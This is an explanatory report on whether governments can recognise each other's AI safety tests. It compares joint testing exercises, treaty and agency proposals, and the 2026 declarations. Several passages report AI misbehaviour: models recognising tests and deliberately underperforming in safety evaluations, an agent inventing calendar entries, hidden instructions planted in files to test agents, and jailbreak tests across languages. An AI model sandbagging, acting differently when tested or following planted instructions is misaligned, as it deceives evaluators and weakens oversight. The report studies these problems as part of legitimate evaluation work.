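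These conditions are harder to copy for the most dangerous products. Correia de Brito and colleagues observe that recognition is easiest in lightly regulated markets, where companies need it least because they can often certify their own products. The 1998 agreement excluded high-risk medical devices, the current one still excludes vaccines, and Australia and New Zealand exempt medicines and hazardous chemicals from theirs. A frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon is more like these products than like telephones. So states would probably need common rules on such dangers before they trusted each other's approvals, and would have to keep revising those rules together. The leisure-boat agreement stopped working after one side updated its law, and AI rules are likely to change much faster than rules for boats.

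## Can one country rely on another's AI safety tests?

A government can safely recognise foreign test results only if its own testers would have got roughly the same scores. But even two accredited laboratories may score the same AI model differently, which would be a problem under a uniform standard too. Government institutes have run joint tests since 2024 to see how closely their results agree.

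### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results and called the exercise a proof of concept. The institutes used public benchmarks (sets of questions with known answers). Strong models had probably already mastered two of them, but this didn't matter much because the institutes wanted to study the testing rather than the model.

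One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. But the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and had extracted its final answers in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, so more than 60% of the errors it first recorded had come from its test setup.

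SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, so a model loses points for making up an answer. The institutes reported an F1 score, which is higher when an answer includes the correct words and leaves out others.

| Institute | How it prompted the model on SQuAD2.0 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |
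| US | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The US team spent more time improving its prompts, and the model did better as a result. All three scores are correct. They differ because the model was tested under different conditions, not because of a bug.

### A pass mark of 80

Suppose all three governments required a score of at least 80 on SQuAD2.0 before a model could go on sale. The US would approve Llama 3.1, and the UK and Singapore would reject it, even though the rule, the model and the questions were the same. If the UK had agreed to accept American approvals, it would have to admit a model that its own testers had failed.

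The problem is worse in tests for dangerous abilities, where a higher score means a more dangerous model. Suppose the same three scores came from a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons, and any model above 80 needed strict safeguards. Only the US would require the safeguards, because only its testers had prompted the model well enough to reveal what it could do. A developer could then benefit from choosing the country with the least thorough testers, even if every country had equally strict rules.

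Chance can also decide whether a model passes when its score is close to the pass mark. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so the model has not clearly passed a mark of 80. Two countries could use identical methods and reach opposite decisions because they picked different questions of the same kind.

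### Ten languages

The network published its second exercise in February 2025. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested whether the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The institutes prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran both models in ten languages, another AI model graded the responses, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

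Safeguards were generally weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10% to 15%. These averages partly hide a problem in Kiswahili, Mandarin and several other languages, where the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. A Kenyan regulator that accepted a foreign approval based only on English tests would not know this.

The grades also depended on the reviewer. Vij and colleagues report that reviewers occasionally changed their own verdicts when they saw the same prompt again. The results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few reviewers.

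In a separate part of the exercise, the UK tested Mistral Large's hacking abilities. This time the members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved them time afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). But the UK ran both hacking benchmarks itself, so this part could not show whether two institutes using the agreed prompts and software would get the same score.

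### Agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use tools and complete tasks in several steps. The same nine members took part, and the US did not. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The UK led tests of hacking.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an agent had to refuse harmful requests to pass. If the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agent had to ignore the instruction without refusing the task. In some tasks, an agent also failed if it could not use its tools. A low pass rate therefore reflects a mixture of dangerous behaviour, excessive caution and incompetence, and a government would want to separate these before relying on the number.

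The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reported a pass rate of about 40% in English. The two agents' best results in any language were about 57% and 35%. Two AI models also graded the agents. They disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks and were usually more lenient. A country that relied on automated grading could therefore approve an agent that human reviewers elsewhere would reject.

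For the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office started with the same settings, then each varied different ones. One model did worse when they made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. The agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but a foreign regulator that saw only the final scores could conclude that a model was harmless when the test was faulty. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also stresses that small design changes can significantly affect results.

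### Korea and Singapore compare results

The network seems to have published no joint exercise since then. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a later one and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). But two of the network's members, South Korea and Singapore, ran one together, which Singapore's AI Safety Institute announced in January 2026 (*Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*).

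*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) gives the full results. Each institute designed six everyday tasks, such as processing a refund or sending a meeting summary to people inside and outside a company. Both institutes ran all 12 tasks ten times with each of three AI models. They used the same criteria and the same AI model as judge, but built their testing software separately. Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to what recognition would require, because two governments agreed on a test and carried it out independently.

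The table shows how often the agent did everything correctly and also handled all the data safely.

| | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that scores are hard to reproduce with separately built software. The gap for Model B on Singapore's tasks supports this conclusion. If the pass mark had been 50%, Singapore would have approved the model and Korea would have rejected it.

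But the other five pairs of figures differ by no more than five percentage points, and Model B comes first in every column. The large gap also came mostly from task completion rather than safety. Model B completed the task correctly in 35 of Singapore's 60 runs and only 21 of Korea's, but it handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's. The two governments would have agreed that this model rarely leaked data in these tasks. This is encouraging for mutual recognition, although 60 runs is a small number and similar totals can hide differences between individual tasks.

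Automated grading also worked better than in 2025. People who checked a tenth of the runs agreed with the automated judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The main reason was probably that the judge checked narrow criteria, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software), instead of whether the agent had behaved safely.

Some disagreements remained about what the criteria meant. In one run, an agent had to summarise a list of software problems without revealing secrets, but it read only the titles. The judge called this safe because the agent never saw the secrets. The human reviewer thought the run had not tested the agent's safety. Countries with a common test would have to settle many such cases before relying on each other's totals.

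### What the network has agreed on

The network began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

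In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus and five open questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state the purpose of a test, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. They had not settled which information evaluators should share, what they should do first when money is short, or how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

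The network completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), around the time of its July meeting in Seoul. It covers automated tests in which a computer, often another AI model, grades the answers. The main recommendations are:

- Evaluators should always score answers in the same way when they compare models.
- They may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do.
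- They should develop their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another.
- They should compare automated grades with human judgments on a sample.
- They should keep full logs and record the model version, provider and settings.

This advice includes reading transcripts, starting with small trial runs and investigating large differences from published scores, which would probably have caught Singapore's problem with GSM8K. It would not have removed the differences on SQuAD2.0, because evaluators would still decide how much to adapt their prompts. Another government could at least see from the records why the scores differed and rerun the test its own way.

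The document leaves out much of what a regulator of frontier models would need. It does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, or how to interpret results. It is advice for independent evaluators, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), so no government has promised to follow it or to accept results from someone who did. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan to work on agents next.

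### Models that recognise a test

Two countries can get the same score for a model and both be wrong. For example, the network's guidance warns that a model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators can check the model's written reasoning for signs of this, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

In the exercise by Korea and Singapore, agents rarely said they were in a simulation, and only in a flight-booking task. One agent could not open the booking site, decided it was in a "demo/test environment", and added invented flights to the user's calendar. This made the agent look worse than it might have in real use. The greater danger is a model that looks safer in tests than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to evidence that some models have begun to deliberately underperform in safety tests, according to AI Evaluation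 Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

Closer agreement on methods could make this problem worse, because a model that recognises a shared test can produce misleading results in every country that uses it. If countries build separate versions, as Korea and Singapore did, a model may recognise one and not another, and a difference in scores would give testers reason to investigate.

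### Unequal access

Most countries cannot check the results they would be asked to recognise. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes in charge of the three network exercises also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running any model, although it is unclear from the records whether this was their choice.

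A country in Kenya's position would struggle to spot mistakes in the results it recognised. In the third exercise, automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan experts are well placed to catch errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the grading. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of the work.

Richer countries also depend on developers for access. The exercises avoided this problem by mostly using models that anyone can download. For the newest closed models, the EU can now demand access by law, but the US approach is largely voluntary. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The following month, more than 100 people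 signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on all frontier developers to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The letter says that developers should not own these evaluators or tie their pay to their findings.

The testers' level of access to the model also matters. A tester who can only send prompts and read answers may miss something that a tester who can examine the model's internal workings would find. A test report would have to state which kind of access the testers had so that another country could judge how much to rely on it.

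### Secret questions

Scientists usually check a result by repeating the experiment, but governments cannot publish the most important AI safety tests. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain correct answers about making one. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators not to publish such material or successful methods of jailbreaking a model.

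Even harmless test questions lose their value once they are public, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. A model trained this way does well on the test without being any better at similar problems. The Canadian advice is to withhold a large proportion of the questions, since developers can use the published ones to generate more training material.

Canada suggests sharing secret material with trusted parties, including the other members of the network. This could work among governments that already exchange sensitive information. Recognition would require other governments to accept a score on questions they had never seen. A government could ask to watch the test or submit some of its own questions, but it would still have to trust that the testers had not warned the developer or left out the hardest questions.

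### The same result, different decisions

Even a perfectly reliable test is not enough to determine whether a model should go on sale. The network told readers not to take the results of its second exercise as a sign of whether any system was unsafe or fit for release. Suppose two governments agree that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack in three of every 100 attempts. One may accept this because the model also helps companies find weaknesses in their own software. The other may want a limit of one in 100 because its hospitals are poorly protected.

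Both governments could recognise the 3% figure and still make different decisions about the model. But if they recognised each other's approvals, the stricter one would have to allow the model. A uniform standard would need a single limit, which the network has not tried to set.

### China's absence

China is not a member of the network, and Australia and Singapore ran the Mandarin tests in the exercises. The results therefore don't show whether Chinese and American testers would reach similar scores, or whether either government would believe the other's. Korea and Singapore could compare every transcript, and the three institutes in the pilot met weekly and shared their code. Rival governments may not be willing to cooperate this closely on tests that concern weapons or hacking.

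Scientists have some contact outside the network. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which followed a scientific meeting in May, lists people from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei alongside a member of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Such meetings could help researchers agree on what to measure. To find out whether the US and China could rely on each other's results, their testers would have to run the same test on the same model and compare the scores. They could begin with a downloadable model and harmless questions, as the pilot did.

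## Which designs have governments and researchers proposed for AI?

Researchers' proposals range from a worldwide ban on large training runs to a common format for test results. The declarations that governments signed in autumn 2026 are vague enough to fit several of these proposals.

### A worldwide halt

The most uniform proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects artificial superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI that would stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. It would sort new training runs by the number of operations they use:

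- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, the developer needs no permission.

These limits are far stricter than any in current law. The EU's threshold is ten times as high and California's is a hundred times as high, and developers there may still exceed them. The model in the earlier example would be 300 times over the limit. People could keep using existing models.

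Scher and colleagues want the same ban everywhere because a single project could endanger everyone. They estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but let others continue, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. States can accept different rules for many products, but a halt with one large gap would let someone else build the dangerous system.

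To enforce the limits, member states would find the world's AI chips and keep track of new ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which are advanced AI chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether the owner was running existing models or training new ones. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden data centres using supply records, power consumption and whistleblowers.

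Counting chips would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations in a year's time could produce a model that would take 3 × 10^24 today, close to what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. After a little over four years, a run of 10^22, which nobody would monitor, could produce a model as capable as those the treaty originally banned.

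The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Governments would interview the people with the skills to do this work, probably thousands or tens of thousands of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a limit on computation would soon fail without these restrictions.

The US and China would set the same rules for every state as the first members of the executive council, and they could admit other members later. Unlike Kant's league, the arrangement would not be purely voluntary, since reluctant states might receive access to AI infrastructure if they joined and face sanctions if they did not. If a state kept working towards superintelligence, members could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

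Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor China wants such a treaty. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the rest as governments become more worried. Even a signed treaty would be fragile because the chips would still exist, and a state that openly withdrew could resume training before the others had time to stop it.

Scher and colleagues disagree with most other proposals about whether anyone can tell that a model is safe. Regulators would normally approve some models under either a uniform standard or mutual recognition. Scher and colleagues think that nobody, including a regulator or an international standards body, knows how to align a superintelligence with human values. If they are right, harmonising approvals would only give every country the same false assurance. Someone who expects tests to reveal dangerous abilities in time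 has much less reason to support a halt, which would mean giving up the benefits of more capable models and the American lead in AI.

### An agency backed by control over chips

One design would let AI development continue under common safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which develops nuclear safeguards, inspects nuclear sites and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The new agency would do the same for frontier AI.

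National governments would still regulate their own developers. Over time they would require a risk assessment before a large training run, stronger protection for model weights, audits of big data centres and independent tests before release. The agency would help governments agree on the details. Security is a good candidate for agreement because the research organisation RAND has already defined five levels of protection for model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Belfield reported that no company had reached it in 2024. Governments could agree on the level a model needs once it has a particular dangerous ability, and a developer would then need only one security plan to satisfy all the governments.

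The agency would monitor individual companies and data centres. It could begin by comparing companies' published safety policies with independent testers' findings. Later it might check remotely for secret training runs by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds too late may be running work its owner has not reported. The auditor would not learn what the work is, which should make companies and governments more willing to allow the check. The agency would introduce on-site inspections last.

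A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to cooperate, because a state could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulatory regime. Belfield points out that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A handful of governments could therefore enforce the agreement by controlling a few companies.

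This incentive is weakest for China, which already makes some of its own AI chips. The US restricts chip sales to China partly to hold back a military rival, and it would have to relax those restrictions to persuade China to accept inspections. Smaller states that want to build data centres have more to gain.

The scheme also relies on frontier training remaining large, expensive and easy to find. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if developers could train frontier models with far less computation or spread the work over many small sites. Even a perfectly monitored training run produces a file that a thief can copy, so an agency that watched only chips would lose track of a stolen model.

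Belfield thought national rules were already converging on compute thresholds of around 10^26 operations. That was too optimistic, because the EU chose a lower threshold and China's filing system does not use one. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a somewhat encouraging precedent, since its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it now has 178 members. But Belfield says that building these institutions may take years or decades, and AI rules written at that pace would be out of date before an international AI agency could begin inspections.

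Belfield also suggests that the US, its allies and their companies could carry out frontier training together in one heavily protected project. Allies would then have a single developer to supervise and little need to recognise one another's approvals. They would still need agreements with rival states, which Belfield leaves to the project's final phase.

### Certifying states instead of companies

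Trager and colleagues, whose proposal borrows from aviation and shipping, would have an international body judge governments and leave the developers to them. Their scheme covers only civilian AI and works as follows:

1. States create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing developers.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and enforces them.
3. The organisation examines each state's laws and how well the state applies them. It certifies the states that pass.
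4. Members ban imports of goods from uncertified states if AI was part of the supply chain.
5. Members also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.
6. The organisation can make both trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that keeps trading with outsiders risks its own certificate.

The last step matters because members would otherwise be tempted to leave the sanctions to each other. A country that kept buying cheap goods from an uncertified state would benefit from the pressure without giving up any trade of its own. If it could lose its certificate, it would have to weigh that trade against its access to every other member.

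The pressure on a state to join grows as more states join. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lax rules are worth 4 a year to a state, and its trade in AI goods and chips with the rest of the world is worth 10. If members account for 30% of this trade, the state would lose 3 by staying out, less than it gains from lax rules, so it stays out. If they account for 50%, it would lose 5, so it joins. The scheme may stall while the members' share is below 40%, but above that it should attract one such state after another, because each new member increases the loss for those still outside.

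Because members can shut outsiders out of a market, leaving becomes less attractive as membership grows, the opposite of what happens with the environmental treaties discussed earlier.

The founders would therefore need to include enough large economies, and the US is the hardest to do without. If it stayed outside, members would have to ban American AI services and any goods that companies had designed or produced with them. Few governments would impose this ban on their own hospitals and banks. The threat of a ban is therefore weak against the states that have most of the frontier developers, although it is strong against small states that have none, where it is least needed.

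Customs officers would also struggle to apply the ban. They can check a ship's certificate, but they can't tell from a pair of shoes whether a chatbot helped design it. A factory could use an openly published model without telling anyone. The ban would probably work better if it covered only AI services and products that contain a model, although it would then put less pressure on outsiders.

Belfield describes the two institutions as points on a spectrum, with one mainly monitoring projects and the other mainly certifying jurisdictions. Certifying jurisdictions requires fewer inspectors and exposes fewer company secrets, so states may accept it more readily. But a competent regulator can still miss a dangerous product, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. An inspector inside the company might catch the mistake.

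The scheme is a common minimum without mutual recognition, because certification lifts the trade ban but doesn't by itself oblige a member to accept another's approval of a particular model. The EU, for example, could accept that the United States is certified and still apply the AI Act to American developers. If members also promised to accept each other's approvals, the scheme would combine a common minimum with recognition. Certification would then work like an equivalence decision that all members make together, which is harder for one government to revoke in a trade dispute.

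### Shared certificates and shared formats

States that want less central control could agree only on how to test models and to accept each other's results. Park's proposal, mentioned earlier, takes this approach. Under Marwala's, states would also recognise core safety standards. Neither proposal needs an international inspectorate. A government would enforce them mainly by no longer accepting certificates from an institute it had stopped trusting.

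Recognition could also develop without a treaty. Belfield suggests that national institutes specialise, with one working on biological risks and another on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. This saves money only if the others rely on the specialist's results. After a few years, a government might have no practical alternative to a foreign test, whatever its law on recognition, and nobody left who could spot an error in that test.

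A shared format for test results would require even less of governments. Each would keep its own tests and limits but record the model's version, the settings, the score and its uncertainty in the same fields. A regulator abroad could then compare reports without first working out what each number meant, and could rerun a test that looked doubtful.

The record could include a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from the file of weights. Changing even one weight changes the code, so a foreign regulator with a copy of the file could check that the model on sale was the one the testers examined. For a closed model, the regulator would need an inspector with access to the developer's servers. Developers update their models often, and each update would produce a new code, so states would have to agree on which changes are small enough to leave a certificate valid.

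Any format can be used for a bad test as easily as for a good one. A format also wouldn't stop a state from allowing a model after a worrying result. It makes cooperation easier for governments that already want to cooperate, but gives the others no reason to start.

| Proposal | What would be the same everywhere | Who checks | What happens to a violator | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A ban on large training runs and related research | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then active disruption | Neither the US nor China supports it |
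| Belfield | Safeguards for frontier developers | An international agency monitors companies and data centres | No imports of advanced chips | A state that makes its own chips has less to lose |
| Trager and colleagues | Minimum standards for national oversight | An international organisation examines governments | Members restrict trade in AI goods and chips | Members could hardly exclude the US |
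| Recognised certificates | Test methods | National institutes | Others stop accepting its certificates | States may disagree about what a result means |
| Shared formats | The way states record results | Anyone who reads the reports | Nothing | A bad test fits the format too |

### The Call for Control

Political leaders began to take up some of these ideas in autumn 2026. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal on 21 September, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. The official version is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks for three things:

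- Companies should develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

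The request for common standards leans towards uniformity, but states can share a testing standard and still set different limits, and they can "coordinate" standards without making them identical. The leaders also ask companies for "mandatory" tests. Companies can't impose tests on their rivals, so this would require a law, and the leaders don't specify whether it should be national or international.

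The institution the leaders describe is closest to Belfield's agency, because it would set standards and help with verification, but it would have less power. They do not propose to withhold chips or ban imports, and the institution would convene states after a model crosses a threshold, when the developer may already have released the model. The leaders ask UN members only to explore the idea.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries backed the Call at its launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 include two from Finland and the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government's version had 21 countries a day later. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. The Call remains open to other leaders.

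Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, describe the leaders behind this effort as a club of Western presidents and prime ministers. Støre told them that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to take part within ten minutes of receiving a text message. The signatories are a much more varied group, including the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of two monarchies, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. States with very different political regimes could evidently agree to this request, though it requires little of most of them because they have no frontier developer to restrain.

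### The Paris Declaration

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted another meeting on 9 November with about 50 people from governments, companies and research groups. Some of them signed a declaration, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Early reports of who signed the Paris declaration differ from later ones. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and notes that others may still join. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian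 list.

The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas in which the participants want urgent results. The French and Dutch versions add "verification", but the commitments that follow contain no verification system.

The Paris meeting brought in France, Japan and the UK, which have substantial testing institutes and had not backed the Call for Control in September. Germany, Australia, Singapore and Kenya had backed the Call but were not on the Dutch list. The five states on both lists are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

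### "Established or recognized"

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with common technical standards and testing tools. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standardised format and to create a public repository for them. This is essentially an agreement to share a format, in the hope of sharing a test method later.

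In a later commitment, the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This wording matters for the choice between designs because a national authority can either write its own standard or recognise one written by somebody else, such as a foreign regulator, an international standards body or a group of companies.

Canada, Japan and the UK could honour this promise in quite different ways:

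- All three recognise the same international standard. The result is a uniform standard in practice, at least until one of them changes its mind.
- Canada recognises Japan's and the UK's standards, and they do the same in return. A developer can then choose one of the three. This would be close to mutual recognition.
- Each establishes its own standard and recognises no other. A developer has to meet all three, as it would have done without the declaration.

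Nobody would break the promise in any of these cases, which is probably one reason governments with such different rules could sign it. But the wording favours national control, because both verbs describe a decision by a national authority and the signatories never promise to accept one another's approvals. Recognition on these terms would be closer to an equivalence decision than to mutual recognition.

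The phrase also fits the EU awkwardly. France, Finland and the Netherlands have to apply the AI Act, but only the Commission's AI Office, which is not a national authority, enforces its rules for general-purpose models. The three governments cannot decide on their own that a model approved in Canada satisfies EU law. They would need the Commission, which signed the Call for Control but is not on either Paris list.

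### What the companies promised

In Paris, developers themselves committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also committed to building mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment goes beyond rules that apply only once a product reaches the market, which matters because a model could escape or be stolen before its release.

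Their promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements, so a company that already lets evaluators in for two weeks before a release could argue that it does enough. The Call for Control had asked for mandatory tests.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objects that the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Stanciuc also notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair, because the signatories set no threshold above which a developer must stop, no deadline for the common framework and no penalty for a company that ignores it. They commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but set no reporting deadlines and leave open whether a new cooperation mechanism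 would help.

The declaration lacks important signatories, and firm limits might have left it with even fewer. Google, Meta and China did not sign, according to Stanciuc. The US did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

A less noticed passage on liability could matter more than the shared format. In it, governments recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". If victims abroad could obtain compensation from a developer, the developer would have to take into account damage that its home government may prefer to ignore. This would reduce governments' incentive to adopt lax rules without requiring them all to adopt the same ones. Courts would still have to trace the damage to a particular model, and a company cannot pay for catastrophic damage that exceeds its assets.

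Three days after the Paris meeting, the UK and Norway signed a smaller agreement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their testing bodies will share methods and knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced models. Both governments also want to promote "more complementary and interoperable international AI governance", which suggests that they expect national rules to remain different. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations.

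### The American position

The US government has objected mainly to central control. At the UN in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take charge of AI governance. A year later, Støre told Zeff and colleagues that the American president seemed to care only about beating China. Støre is a critic of American policy, but his account fits the views of other leaders and aides they spoke to, who thought the US was reluctant to address the risks.

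These objections apply more strongly to some designs than to others. Belfield's agency and Trager's organisation would give an international body a say over American regulation, and MIRI's treaty would end the race that the US wants to win. Accepting another country's test results would leave American officials in charge, and the US already belongs to the international network of testing institutes. A technical agreement on tests therefore seems much easier for the US to accept than a treaty on rules. Bessent's presence in Paris suggests that the administration wants to know what the others are planning.

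### China's proposals

China has been more willing to support international institutions, on its own terms. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports talks within the UN on creating an institution to govern AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presents the organization largely as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules.

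The 2023 initiative also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. China would therefore struggle to accept Belfield's limits on chip exports or Trager's trade restrictions unless it helped to design them and expected to be certified. It would see a club that writes standards without it and then denies chips to outsiders as much like the American export controls it already complains about.

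The initiative asks companies to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws when they supply AI products abroad. This is national treatment, which leaves little room for a country to accept another's approval of a chatbot, particularly since China's own assessments deal so much with political content. Accepting foreign test results on a few shared dangers, such as biological weapons, would conflict less with this principle.

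China and the US disagree most over who should set the rules. China would accept a role for the UN, where it can win support from many developing countries, while the US distrusts international control in general. Both would keep the final decision about models in their own markets, so any agreement they could both sign would probably have to leave that decision to them.

### The UN and the G20

The UN provides a forum for discussing AI governance but has not tried to write binding rules. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, its members supported making different approaches to AI governance more compatible. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first two Dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence without telling governments what to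 do, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military uses.

Almost every state can take part in the Dialogue, including the many that have no testing institute and are not invited to meetings such as the one in Paris. Its size makes it a poor place to negotiate the details of a dangerous-capability test, but it could help decide which dangers a common minimum should cover.

The Security Council can bind states, but the US, China, Russia, France and the UK can each veto its resolutions. Of these five, only France and the UK have signed the Paris Declaration. A Council decision to require tests or restrict chips could pass only if the US, China and Russia voted for it or abstained.

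Some leaders are looking for a smaller forum. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff and colleagues. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board agrees on standards for banks and reviews how countries apply them, but leaves lawmaking and enforcement to national authorities. A similar body for AI could produce common minimum standards without requiring the US to accept an international regulator.

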